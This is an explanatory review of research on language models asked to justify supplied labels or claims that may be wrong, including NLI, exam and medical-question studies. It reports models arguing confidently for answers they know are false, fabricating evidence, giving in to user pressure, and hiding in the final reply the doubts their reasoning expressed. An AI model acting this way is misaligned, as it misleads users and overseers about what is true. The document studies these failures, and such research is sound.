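# How language models justify a label they are given when the label may be wrong

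## What it means to ask a model to justify a given label

A large language model is a program that writes text in answer to a prompt, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A prompt can contain an item, such as a pair of sentences, an exam question or a factual claim, and a label for that item, which may be a class, an answer or a verdict. It can then ask the model to explain why the label is right. The label in the prompt is the *supplied label*. It comes from a person, a dataset or another program and is chosen before the model writes anything. A *justification* is text that offers a reason for the supplied label. Research papers also call it a rationale or an explanation.

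Datasets usually record one label per item as the correct one, called the *gold label*. When a model is given a correct gold label, asking it to justify that label is like asking a tutor to explain a worked answer. But the same prompt can be used with any label, and gold labels are sometimes wrong.

People were asked to justify given labels before models were. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, describes how paid annotators produced e-SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 written explanations. Annotators saw a pair of sentences with its label, highlighted the words that mattered for that label, and wrote down why it held. Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, gave the task to GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Their prompt showed 8 to 24 solved cases, each with an item, the gold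 label, the question "why?" and an explanation, followed by a new item with its gold label and "why?" but no explanation. They supplied the gold label because they had found in pilot studies that it was hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with its label. They also found that GPT-3 could write competitive explanations of the gold label even for items it had predicted incorrectly, so it could argue for a label it had not chosen. Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, later gave models wrong answers and told them to convince the audience that each was "definitely correct".

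### A bus stop and five replies

Many of the experiments use *natural language inference* (NLI), the task used in e-SNLI. Each item has two sentences, a premise that the reader takes as true and a hypothesis. The label is *entailment* if the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* if the premise rules it out, and *neutral* if neither holds.

For example, the premise might be "A woman in a red coat waits at a bus stop" and the hypothesis "She is going to work." The gold label is neutral, because she may be going to work or to the cinema. A prompt could instead give the label "contradiction" and ask the model why it is right. These invented replies show five ways the model could respond.

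| Kind of reply | What the model might write |
|---|---|
| Objection | "Contradiction does not look right here. The premise leaves the woman's destination open, so neutral fits better." |
| Specific argument | "The woman is waiting, so she is standing still. Someone who is going to work is on the move. She cannot be doing both at once." |
| Vacuous justification | "The premise describes a woman in a red coat at a bus stop, while the hypothesis states that she is going to work. The two statements contradict each other." |
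| Invented evidence | "The woman has a suitcase and a plane ticket with her, so she is on her way to the airport and not to work." |
| Drift towards the true label | "She might be going to work, but she might also be visiting a friend, and the premise gives no hint either way. The label is therefore contradiction." |

An objection is a response that calls the supplied label wrong or declines to defend it. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) asked models to explain every possible label of an NLI pair but let them skip any label that had no reasonable defence. Instead of an explanation, one of Meta's Llama models sometimes wrote a note saying that the context did not support the statement, so there were no explanations for why it was true. The researchers removed these notes by hand because they contained no argument for any label. This suited their purpose, but it means that a published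 set of machine explanations may lack objections because researchers removed them.

The specific argument in the table is bad, but it has content because it relies on reading "going" as bodily movement. GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, gave a similar kind of argument in an example from Ajwani and colleagues. The premise describes two boys throwing pebbles into water, and the hypothesis repeats this with fewer details, so the gold label is entailment. When given the label "neutral", the model described the hypothesis as an accurate but incomplete summary of the premise, as though "neutral" meant "incomplete".

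A justification is vacuous if it would fit any pair in the dataset once that pair's sentences were substituted in. Humans write vacuous justifications too. Camburu listed templates for them, such as the whole premise followed by "implies" and the whole hypothesis, and searched e-SNLI for explanations that differed from a template by fewer than ten characters. Annotators rewrote the matching explanations, which made up 11 percent of the dataset.

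Invented evidence is a different failure, because the argument about the suitcase would be fair if there were a suitcase. A reader has to see the premise to notice that there isn't one.

Drift occurs in practice. The fact-checking system in *Entailed Opinion Matters* (Kumar, Garg and colleagues, 2025) prompts a model to argue against every claim, including true ones. One true claim was that foreign aid is less than 1 percent of the US federal budget. Given the label "False", the model wrote that the claim was misleading, but then put foreign assistance in 2019 at about 0.9 percent of the federal budget, which supports the claim.

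### What the model samples

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, write the task as P(R | Q, A): the probability of a text R given a query Q and an answer A. In the example, Q is the pair of sentences and A is "contradiction". Because the model writes one token at a time, this probability is a product:

P(R | Q, A) = P(r₁ | Q, A) × P(r₂ | Q, A, r₁) × P(r₃ | Q, A, r₁, r₂) × …

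At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far and draws one. A affects these probabilities only as part of that text. No factor in the product checks A against Q, and the distribution is as well defined when A is "contradiction" as when it is "neutral". The distribution also depends on the wording of the instruction, which the notation omits.

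Whether A is true can still affect the model's response. A model whose training favoured correcting mistakes may put most of its probability on objections when A is false. This effect depends on tendencies the model picked up in training, which can differ from model to model.

The probability that the model would choose the label itself is a separate quantity, P(A | Q). Suppose a model labelling the bus-stop pair on its own would answer "contradiction" 2 percent of the time. If it answers first and then explains, the probability of a particular answer and explanation is P(A | Q) × P(R | Q, A). Because the first factor is only 0.02 for "contradiction", the model rarely defends that label. Supplying the label removes this factor, so every run starts from "contradiction".

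The task is therefore similar to a model explaining its own answer, since the second factor has the same form in both cases and only the source of A differs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a typical prompt for self-explanation, which asks the model to predict an answer from a passage and then say why that answer follows. Models defend their own errors in this setting too. In *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024) asked a model for 1/7 + 1/17 + 0.54 and received 0.8117, though the correct result is about 0.7417. When asked to explain, the model wrote that the two fractions add up to 0.7117 and that adding 0.54 gives 0.8117, although 0.7117 + 0.54 is 1.2517. Such cases are only indirect evidence about supplied labels, because the model had assigned the wrong answer enough probability to produce it, and a model may treat its own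 earlier words differently from a label in a user's request.

Unlike a model justifying a given label, a model using *chain-of-thought* prompting writes intermediate steps before the answer. The steps come from P(R | Q) and the answer from P(A | Q, R), so no written answer influences the steps. However, *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) points out that a system that writes its rationale first must still implicitly predict a label to have something to explain.

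Experiments with hints are easier to confuse with asking a model to justify a given label, because their prompts also push the model toward a wrong answer. In these experiments, a researcher plants a cue, such as a pattern in the order of the answer choices across the solved examples, and asks the model for its own answer. The model can ignore the cue and still do what the prompt asks, whereas a model told to justify a supplied label can avoid defending it only by departing from the instruction. Ajwani and colleagues make this distinction themselves. Their prompts plant no pattern and openly instruct the model to explain an incorrect answer.

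### Plausibility and faithfulness

Researchers judge explanations by two standards that are easy to confuse. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is true. *Faithfulness* is how well it reflects what produced the model's answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) takes its version of this definition from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. Camburu distinguishes both from correctness, which means that the explanation gives a valid argument for the right label, regardless of what happened inside the model.

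The concept of plausibility also applies to justifications of supplied labels, as long as one specifies the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, observe that a layperson may accept a medical explanation full of technical terms whose flaw a doctor would spot. Likewise, in the bus stop example, someone who knows the NLI definitions will spot the flaw in the argument about standing still sooner than someone who does not.

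Faithfulness is hard to apply to a given label, because the standard tests assume that the model made a decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a test that inserts something into the input, then records whether the insertion changed the model's decision and whether the explanation mentions it. A faithful explanation mentions the insertion if and only if it changed the decision, and the score is the correlation between the two records over a whole dataset. When the prompt fixes the label, no insertion can change it, so the first record is always "no", and a correlation with a constant is undefined.

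*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes another test, in which a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. This test also fails here, because a justification of "contradiction" for the woman at the bus stop would lead an observer to expect "contradiction" for a man at a tram stop, where the model on its own would probably answer "neutral".

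Taken literally, a request to justify the label "contradiction" has only one faithful answer, which is that the prompt contained the word. That leaves two narrower questions. The first is whether the model, when free to choose, gives the label it has just defended. If it doesn't, the justification misrepresents the model's own answer. The second is how much the justification's wording depends on the supplied label, which is called *anchoring*. Neither question covers whether the justification reports the reasons of whoever assigned the label, which the model usually has no access to.

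Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that even a model's explanation of its own output fails as an account of how that output arose. When a model is asked to explain an output, it runs the same program again, predicting tokens that suit the request. A real account would draw on the parameters, activations or training data behind the output. If the program cannot consult these while it writes the explanation, the explanation can report them only by accident. Asking for the answer and explanation in a single prompt may change the wording of both, but it gives the program no better access to this information. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside what they explain, and considers even "justification" too generous a word for them, describing them instead as "samples from the space of texts with the shape of justifications".

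This conclusion depends on models lacking access to their own workings, which Sarkar argues from the way the text is produced but does not measure. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that self-explanations do help observers predict what models will do, so such texts can carry information about a model without being reports of its workings. The dispute matters less for supplied labels, because the model never produced an O, and even perfect access to its own workings would reveal no decision in favour of "contradiction". The justification can still serve as an argument for a person to check, a use that Sarkar and Herrewijnen and colleagues both see for model explanations.

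### Where the task occurs

Dataset builders were the first to ask models to justify given labels, and they now also supply labels that may be wrong. Zuo and colleagues ask a model to explain all three NLI labels for each sentence pair, then to score how well each explanation supports its label. They treat a label as an annotation error if all its explanations score low. The model has to try to defend wrong labels because the method must distinguish them from labels on which competent annotators merely disagree.

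Fact-checking systems use this task to produce written reasons for verdicts. Kumar and colleagues first have a model sort the evidence sentences into supporting and refuting ones. The model then writes one justification for "True" and one for "False", each of 150 words or fewer, and a second model reads both and decides. When a claim is plainly true or false, one of the two justifications must defend the wrong verdict. On RAW-FC, a dataset of 2,012 claims, the best version reached a macro-F1 of 0.88 (an accuracy measure averaged over the classes, with a maximum of 1), compared with 0.61 for the best earlier system. However, the prompt for the sorting step includes a slot for the claim's label, and if the gold label filled it, part of that gain comes from showing the model the correct answer. When a claim has no evidence on one side, the model writes that side's justification from what it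 learned in training, and may invent evidence.

Developers also use the task to make training data. Step-by-step solutions are scarce, but expert-checked question-answer pairs are plentiful, so developers give a model both the question and the answer and have it write the reasoning that should connect them, as Peng and colleagues describe. They then train another model on the result, though that model will later have to reason without seeing the answer. If the answer in a pair is wrong, the first model is still prompted to write reasoning that leads to it.

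Some consumer apps offer something similar with "why is this correct?" buttons. The language-learning app Duolingo marks a learner's translation as correct or incorrect, then offers a button named Explain My Answer. For "una maleta" (a suitcase), it explains that *maleta* is feminine and takes *una*; for "la niño", it explains that *niño* is masculine and needs *el*. The feature uses AI and was due to become free for all learners on 1 January 2026, according to GamesBeat's *Duolingo makes its AI-powered ‘Explain My Answer’ feature free for all users*. Because the explanation comes after the verdict, a learner who pressed the button when the app had marked a valid translation wrong would be asking it to justify a wrong label.

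## Whether the model objects to the label or argues for it

A learner who asks an app to explain a wrong verdict needs the model to object. Zuo and colleagues made this easy with a prompt that let models skip any label that seemed false. For each of 500 sentence pairs, they made a separate request for each of the three NLI labels. They tested four models from 2024, two sizes of Llama with 8 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen with 7 and 72 billion.

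The models hardly ever declined to justify a label. Llama-8B, Llama-70B and Qwen-72B each justified an average of 3.00 labels per pair, the maximum. Qwen-7B averaged 2.87, leaving about 65 of the 1,500 labels without a justification. Llama-70B wrote all 17 of the protest notes that the researchers deleted by hand, compared with about 4,000 explanations.

### What human experts did with the same pairs

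The 500 pairs come from VariErr, a dataset that Weber-Genzel and colleagues built in 2024 to separate annotation errors from honest disagreement. In the first of two rounds, four experts labelled the pairs and explained each label. In the second, they read everyone's labels and explanations and judged whether each explanation supported its label. A label counted as an error if the experts who gave it no longer accepted their own explanations for it, and as legitimate variation if they still did, even when other experts had chosen differently. EVADE copies both rounds with models in place of the experts.

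The experts explained 1.76 labels per pair in the first round and stood by 1.50 in the second. These figures are not directly comparable with the models' 3.00, because the experts explained labels they had picked themselves, while the models received every label in turn. Experts asked to defend all three might also have found something to write for each. Still, the experts stood by only half of the available labels on average, so about 750 of the 1,500 had no expert support at the end, and three of the four models justified practically all of those.

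Four experts can miss a reasonable reading, so Zuo and colleagues also needed a broader reference. All 500 pairs appear in ChaosNLI, a 2020 collection for which Nie and colleagues gathered 100 crowdworkers' labels for each item. Each pair therefore has a distribution of labels instead of one gold label. A pair might have 60 votes for neutral, 35 for entailment and 5 for contradiction.

To compare a model's justifications with distributions like these, the researchers gave equal probability to every label the model had justified. If it had justified only entailment and neutral, each got one half. If it had justified all three labels, each got one third, whatever the sentences were about. The researchers then used these distributions to train BERT and RoBERTa, two small, older language models. The results for Llama-8B, Llama-70B and Qwen-72B were identical to four decimal places, as one would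 expect if all three had produced the same flat distribution for every pair. A justification from one of these models gave no information about whether the label was right.

### Asking the model to grade its own justifications

In EVADE's second step, each model scores the validity of its own justifications between 0 and 1. The prompt describes them as reasons that annotators wrote, and the score is the model's estimate of the probability that a reason "makes sense for the label". Zuo and colleagues ran this step in three ways, showing the model one justification alone, all of its own justifications for the pair, or all four models' justifications for the pair, about 42 in total.

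| Model | Labels justified per pair | Average score, each alone | Average score, with its own others | Average score, with all four models' | Labels left per pair in the last setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 3.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 2.35 |
| Llama-70B | 3.00 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 2.33 |
| Qwen-7B | 2.87 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 1.49 |
| Qwen-72B | 3.00 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 2.15 |

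A label counted as kept if at least one of its justifications scored above a threshold, which the researchers set separately for each model and setting, using the human data as a guide. When the models saw each justification alone, they kept between 2.73 and 2.99 labels per pair, so they retracted very few. They were more critical when they could also see rival justifications. This fits how people read arguments, since a case for "contradiction" looks weaker beside a good case for "neutral".

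A model that gives a wrong label a high score isn't always making a mistake, though, because it is prompted to judge whether the reason makes sense for the label. A reader could agree that it does and still think the label is wrong. A low score also doesn't always mean the model has detected a wrong label. Zuo and colleagues suspect that dozens of competing explanations overwhelm the smaller models. Qwen-7B's drop to 0.38 supports this, because its surviving labels made poor training data.

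For the larger models, scoring brought the labels closer to human opinion. The researchers measured the distance with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match and grows the more they differ. The divergence generally fell as the threshold rose to about 0.8, then increased at higher thresholds as the filter started to remove good labels.

The fine-tuning results show the same pattern. BERT and RoBERTa trained first on 392,000 ordinary NLI examples and then on the EVADE distributions, before predicting the crowd's votes on 550 other ChaosNLI items. With Llama-70B's unscored labels, BERT reached a weighted F1 of 0.45 and a KL divergence of 0.118. These figures improved to 0.62 and 0.072 after Llama-70B scored its own justifications along with all the others. With Qwen-7B's labels, similar scoring more than doubled the divergence, from 0.108 to 0.257.

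KL divergence can be misleading here because it penalises confident errors heavily. A model trained to spread its probability across labels can therefore score close to the crowd while distinguishing poorly between individual pairs. The experts' own first-round labels gave BERT a divergence of 0.170, worse than the 0.118 from labels that treated every pair alike, but they also gave it a higher F1, at 0.58 against 0.45. When the researchers instead used the models' scores to prune the experts' first-round labels, F1 rose for every combination of scoring model and setting, but divergence improved in only one of the 24 comparisons.

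A model's scores for its own justifications can improve a dataset on average, but they were much less useful for finding the particular labels that experts had retracted. Zuo and colleagues ranked labels by score and computed average precision, which would be 100 if all the retracted labels came first. Random ranking gives 14.7. Llama-70B reached 26.8 when it saw all four models' justifications, but the other eleven combinations ranged from 13.6 to 22.6. An existing method that tracks how a classifier learns each label during training scored 22.8, higher than all eleven.

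### Arguing against an answer the model can give

Some NLI labels are debatable, so a model that defends all three might only be accepting alternative readings. Exam questions leave less room for such readings. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, used 2,052 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. They instructed seven models to write an argument for each wrong option, in 1, 3, 5 or 10 sentences. This is very close to justifying a supplied label, because the researchers chose the answer and told the model to support it. A refusal appeared as a fixed marker in the reply.

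Models often argued for a wrong option on questions they also answered correctly. GPT-5.1 did both on 89 percent of the questions, averaged over the four lengths, and the average for all seven models was 80 percent. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest figure, 59 percent. The researchers attributed this to the model answering fewer questions correctly.

The second stage of the experiment tested whether these arguments could change a model's own answer. In a fresh session, each model answered the question. If it was right, it then saw the argument it had written earlier for a wrong option, without being told its source. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned its correct answer 97.3 percent of the time. GPT-5.1 did so only 23.4 percent of the time, even though it had often written arguments for wrong options.

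Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested more directly whether models recognise the flaws they write. They had ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, write an answer with a specified kind of explanation. In a separate call, the same model judged whether the text had the requested property. In one test, the model had to pick a wrong answer and argue for it confidently. The example in the prompt was that Venus must be the planet closest to the Sun because its thick atmosphere traps the most heat. A second test required a correct answer with a false explanation, and a third required a correct answer with an explanation that lacked a necessary step. For comparison, a fourth test required a correct answer with a sound explanation.

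The evaluator only answered yes or no, so guessing would agree with the instruction half the time. The researchers corrected for this with

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5),

which makes chance 0 and perfect agreement 1.

| What the model had to write | Corrected agreement, all models |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer, wrong reason | 0.79 |
| Correct answer, correct reason | 0.66 |
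| Correct answer, wrong reason | 0.58 |
| Correct answer, incomplete reason | −0.08 |

The 0.79 corresponds to about 90 percent raw agreement. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers counted only items that the model had answered correctly in its ordinary form. So models wrote confident arguments for wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly, and usually called those arguments wrong when shown them again. This is good evidence that a model can argue for an answer without rating it as true.

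The lower rows are harder to interpret. The evaluator can reject a text with a wrong answer without examining the reasoning, but when the answer is correct, it has to find the flaw in the explanation, and agreement falls to 0.58. Models differed widely, with GPT-4o at 1.00 and GPT-5 at −0.05. A low value can mean that the model missed its own flaw or that it failed to write a flawed explanation. Agreement on incomplete reasons was slightly worse than chance, so a missing step may be harder to notice than a false one. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that a general tendency to answer "yes" could raise agreement, since "yes" was the consistent answer in all four tests.

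In their experiment, models also declined 7.63 percent of the requests for explanations, and the researchers excluded these cases from the scores. GPT-5.2, for example, replied to a question about exercise that it could not provide an intentionally wrong explanation. The true rate of reluctance may be higher, because this figure appears to cover all the explanation tests, including the honest one, which gave models nothing to refuse. The prompts also discouraged objections. They said that the task was for research, so models should not admit the flaw or say that they could not answer. EVADE's prompt invited abstention, yet its models abstained less often. All of these models predate the leading systems of late 2026, which may object more or less often.

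### When the false claim is part of a question

Users more often ask a question that takes a false claim for granted than tell the model a claim is wrong and ask it to defend it. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested models on about 13,000 true and false claims about health, science and general knowledge. They phrased each claim at five levels of insistence. For the false claim that the Great Sphinx of Giza is east of the Nile, the user at level 0 asks whether it is true. At level 1 the user has heard the claim and wants to know more, and at level 2 the user calls it widely accepted and asks for further evidence. At level 3 the user asks for help writing an article that confirms the claim, and at level 4 the user demands a comprehensive report that confirms it.

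Levels 3 and 4 are close to the task of justifying a supplied label. The user has fixed the verdict as "true" and asked for supporting text, so the model can object only by departing from the request. At the lower levels, a correction is itself a helpful answer. Even at the top level, the user appears to believe the claim, and the prompt doesn't state that the claim is wrong, unlike Mancoridis and Hitzig's prompts.

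The table shows the percentage of false claims that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they reply, did not contradict in their replies. This includes both claims they endorsed and claims on which they stayed neutral.

| Model, with reasoning on | Level 0 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 21 | 37 | 50 | 70 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 20 | 31 | 40 | 45 |
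| Qwen 3 32B | 21 | 32 | 39 | 47 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 21 | 33 | 39 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 | 26 | 32 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 24 | 30 | 41 |

Models may not know that some of the claims are false, which can explain much of the first column, where the user only wants to know whether the claim is true. But the claims are the same in every column, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the rise from left to right. Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted 84 percent of the false claims when the question was neutral and 59 percent when the user demanded a report. Reasoning helped somewhat, since the same model contradicted only 45 percent at level 4 with reasoning switched off. Another model, GPT-OSS 20B, labelled the replies. Its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators (an F1 of 0.93), so labelling errors are unlikely to account for differences this large.

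Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 replies in which GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B supported false claims, along with the reasoning that preceded them. The models expressed doubt in their reasoning in 57 percent of cases. In 43 percent, they selected favourable facts, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. They fabricated evidence in about 12 percent, almost always at levels 3 and 4. A reader who sees only the finished report may therefore miss doubts that the model wrote down in its reasoning.

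Models endorse false claims much less often when a user only states the claim alongside a question. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials in which someone posing as a physician, nurse, medical student or layperson stated a false medical claim. Five open-weight models endorsed the claim in 2.53 percent of trials when it came with the original question, and switched to it in 6.99 percent when it came as a challenge to a correct answer they had already given. Half of the trials supplied the verified answer in the instructions, but even without it the rates were only 3.73 and 7.80 percent. The models and claims differ from those in the presupposition experiment, and the scoring is more lenient because a neutral reply does not count as giving in. Still, the gap suggests that asking a model to write in favour of a claim has more effect than stating the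 claim to it.

A reply can also object and comply at once. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,103 patients' questions from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians reply. In each case, the clinician had corrected a mistaken assumption instead of answering the question. In an example modelled on these posts, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has a red, injured toe and asks how best to remove a splinter. A safe reply tells her to have the toe examined promptly, because infections in diabetic feet can spread quickly. A reply that also explains how to remove the splinter accepts her assumption that she can treat it at home.

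The researchers gave 100 of the questions to five models and scored each reply on two separate measures. A reply *addressed* false assumptions if it explicitly corrected at least one, and *accommodated* a false assumption if it still gave the advice that the assumption called for. Physicians wrote a test of accommodation for each question, such as whether the reply describes splinter removal.

| Model | Addressed a false assumption (%) | Accommodated it (%) |
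|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78 | 60 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 72 | 80 |
| MedGemma-27b | 71 | 74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50 | 74 |

GPT-5 must have done both in at least 61 of the 100 replies, since 88 and 73 add up to 161. Physicians looked closely at ten of its replies that contained a correction. In three of them, the correction took up at most 5 percent of the text, and the physicians described such corrections as "drowned out" by the rest. Anyone who counts objections by looking for a sentence of disagreement would score these replies as successes.

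When Sambara and colleagues listed the false assumptions in the prompt, the models addressed at least one in 92 to 100 percent of replies, but they still accommodated the assumptions in 33 percent (Claude Opus 4.5) to 60 percent (GPT-5). The researchers suggest that models learn in training to treat helpfulness as answering the question asked. Their dataset can't be used to compare models with clinicians, because it includes only cases where a clinician corrected the patient. It also doesn't cover the opposite failure, in which a model corrects a patient who was right.

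A model given the wrong label "contradiction" might call it doubtful in the first line of its reply and then defend it for three paragraphs. A dataset builder who kept those paragraphs as training data would have a justification of the wrong label, and could easily lose the objection in processing.

### Choice blindness in people and models

People also give reasons for choices they never made, which psychologists call *choice blindness*. In the original experiment by Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters used sleight of hand to show them the rejected face as if they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and they often explained what they liked about a face they had turned down.

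Later work shows that how often people notice a wrong outcome depends heavily on the cues they have. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), 80 participants did the task on a computer, where they chose a face with a mouse and could press a button to say they preferred the other one. When the program secretly swapped the faces, participants accepted the wrong one in 77 percent of trials. When it instead dragged the cursor to the face they did not want, they felt the movement go astray and accepted that face in only 27 percent.

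Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with text. Fifty people read pairs of chatbot replies and picked the better one, as paid annotators do when companies collect preference data for training. In 200 trials, participants then had to justify their choice on a page that showed the reply they had rejected as the one they had picked. They missed 91 percent of these swaps, and their justifications were similar to genuine ones in length and writing time. One participant, who had chosen a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the other reply as "specific and accurate" after the swap, although it described Lucifer as a planet. Some justifications still matched the original choice, and others contained only vague praise that would have suited either reply.

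Wu then tried a version on fifteen language models. Each model compared two replies and gave its reasons. The next message, calmly worded, attributed the opposite choice to the model and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5 percent of cases, while the other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33.0 percent. Most models therefore did much better than people, but they could look up their original choice in the conversation, whereas Wu's participants had to remember theirs.

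Wu tested how much the written reasons had helped by running a version in which the model's first reply contained only its choice. Acceptance of the false attribution rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, most of all in DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. The abstract's description of blindness surging "from near-zero to over 50%" applies only to DeepSeek-R1. Six models still detected the false attribution almost perfectly.

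Open pressure had a much stronger effect. When Wu credited models with the right choice but pushed them to change it, they gave in at a median rate of 91.4 percent across the thirteen models with usable results. The models were judging which of two replies was better, often a close call, which may explain why they gave in much more readily than models did over medical facts in Ping and colleagues' trials.

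A wrong argument can also be more persuasive to a model when the model is told that it wrote the argument. In a variant of their experiment, Nikeghbal and colleagues told each model that it had written the argument for the wrong option in an earlier session. This was true, but the model had no record of that session and could not check. Every model abandoned its correct answers more often when told this, by 7.1 percentage points on average and by 18.7 for the smallest Qwen model.

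A model asked to justify a label may have made no earlier choice that the label contradicts, unlike a participant in a choice blindness study, whose actual choice has been swapped for another. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers told a model to choose secretly among ten options. Its later answers were spread across all ten, because the instruction had not fixed a choice. Once the conversation contained a particular choice, the model gave that option about 99.9 percent of the probability, and its explanations changed to match whichever option was there. A request to justify a supplied label usually puts the model in a similar position, with a label in the text and no earlier answer of its own to compare it with. To object, the model has to work out the answer afresh while under an instruction to justify the label.

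## How to score a justification for structure and content

When a model defends the label "contradiction" for the woman at the bus stop, it may write an argument about standing still or merely repeat the two sentences. Most readers would call the argument structured and the repetition vague. To compare models over thousands of items, researchers need to express such judgments as numbers. Some give readers a rubric, a list of features to check. Others show the justification to a second model and measure how much better it guesses the label.

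### Rubrics

*Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) presents a rubric based on those teachers use to mark essays. The rubric sorts explanations into three nested types.

| Type | What the text must contain | What makes it good |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary | A choice and a reason for it | Grammar, word choice, cohesion, conciseness, appropriateness and coherence |
| Justification | All of the above, plus evidence | All of the above, plus plausible evidence |
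| Argument | All of the above, plus emotional appeals or qualifiers such as hedges | All of the above, plus a clear stance |

"Justification" is narrower here than in ordinary use, because a reason without evidence counts only as commentary. The argument about standing still would probably count as a justification, since it cites the woman's waiting as evidence. The invented suitcase would probably count too, unless the evaluator checked it against the premise, because a suitcase at a bus stop is plausible.

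An evaluator answers a series of yes/no questions, working up from commentary. If the choice or the reason is missing, the text has no type. If the text fails any of the six basic qualities, the evaluator labels it a "bad commentary" and stops, even if it also cites evidence.

To test the rubric, the researchers collected about 26,000 explanations from seven people and six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The people and models chose the most likely continuation of a scene, identified logical fallacies, answered reading comprehension questions and graded learners' essays. They explained the answers they had chosen themselves, and the researchers kept the explanations of wrong answers. Two experts and GPT-4o then applied the rubric to 920 of the explanations.

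In three of the four tasks, wrong answers tended to come with commentary and right answers with justification. In the fourth, fallacy detection, models tended to write arguments, the richest type, when they were wrong. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues suspect this is because more than one fallacy can fit the same item.

This evidence is too weak to justify treating vagueness as a sign of a wrong answer. Most explanations were justifications, and the models graded 52 percent of the essays wrongly, so many wrong answers must have come with evidence. Hard questions may also produce both more mistakes and vaguer explanations, in which case the wrong answers would not be causing the vagueness. The models' bad explanations failed mostly on conciseness, so under the stopping rule some of the "commentaries" may be wordy texts that did contain evidence. The result also may not apply to a model given a wrong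 label, because the model may be able to produce the right one, while a writer who picks a wrong answer often lacks the relevant knowledge.

An earlier scheme classifies flaws instead of types. Gu, Tafjord and Clark (2023), in *Digital Socrates*, had critics name the most serious flaw in an explanation, suggest a correction and give a score from 0 (completely wrong) to 5 (completely correct). They used eight categories of flaw:

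- misunderstanding the question or the answer options
- lack of justification, where the text only states the answer
- incorrect information
- missing information
- incorrect reasoning
- incomplete reasoning that stops short of the answer
- an answer that doesn't match the explanation's conclusion
- irrelevant or redundant material

Several of these match the replies in the bus stop example. Lack of justification covers the vacuous reply, incorrect information covers the suitcase, and a mismatched answer covers the reply that leans towards "neutral" before giving the label "contradiction".

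Four models, from Llama2-7B to GPT-4, again explained their own answers, this time to science and commonsense questions. Thirteen percent of the explanations for right answers had a significant flaw, and some explanations for wrong answers made valid points. For example, GPT-3.5 wrongly attributed a lawnmower's heat and noise to "mechanical advantage", but correctly noted that both are forms of energy. The critic gave this explanation 2 out of 5.

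The critic sees the correct answer, and the score combines truth with structure. This helps anyone who wants correct explanations, but a tightly argued case for a wrong label and a sloppy one can both score low. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) and *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) separated truth from structure in their human evaluations. Crowdworkers judged whether an explanation justified the given answer, and a "no" scored −1. After a "yes", they rated how much the explanation added beyond the question and answer, from 0 for nothing to 3 for enough. The instructions warned that the answer might be wrong and told raters to ignore this. On that scale, a vacuous justification of the label "contradiction" should get 0, while a specific one could get 3.

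### Guessing the label from the text

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers also use models as readers. *Simulatability* is the extent to which an observer can predict a model's answers, and an explanation is useful by this standard if it improves the predictions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, measure the improvement as

simulatability gain = Acc(qr → a) − Acc(q → a),

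where q is the question, r is the explanation, a is the answer to guess and Acc is the share of correct guesses. The observer is usually a small model trained for the purpose. If it guesses 400 of 1,000 labels from the questions alone and 700 when it also sees the explanations, the gain is 0.30.

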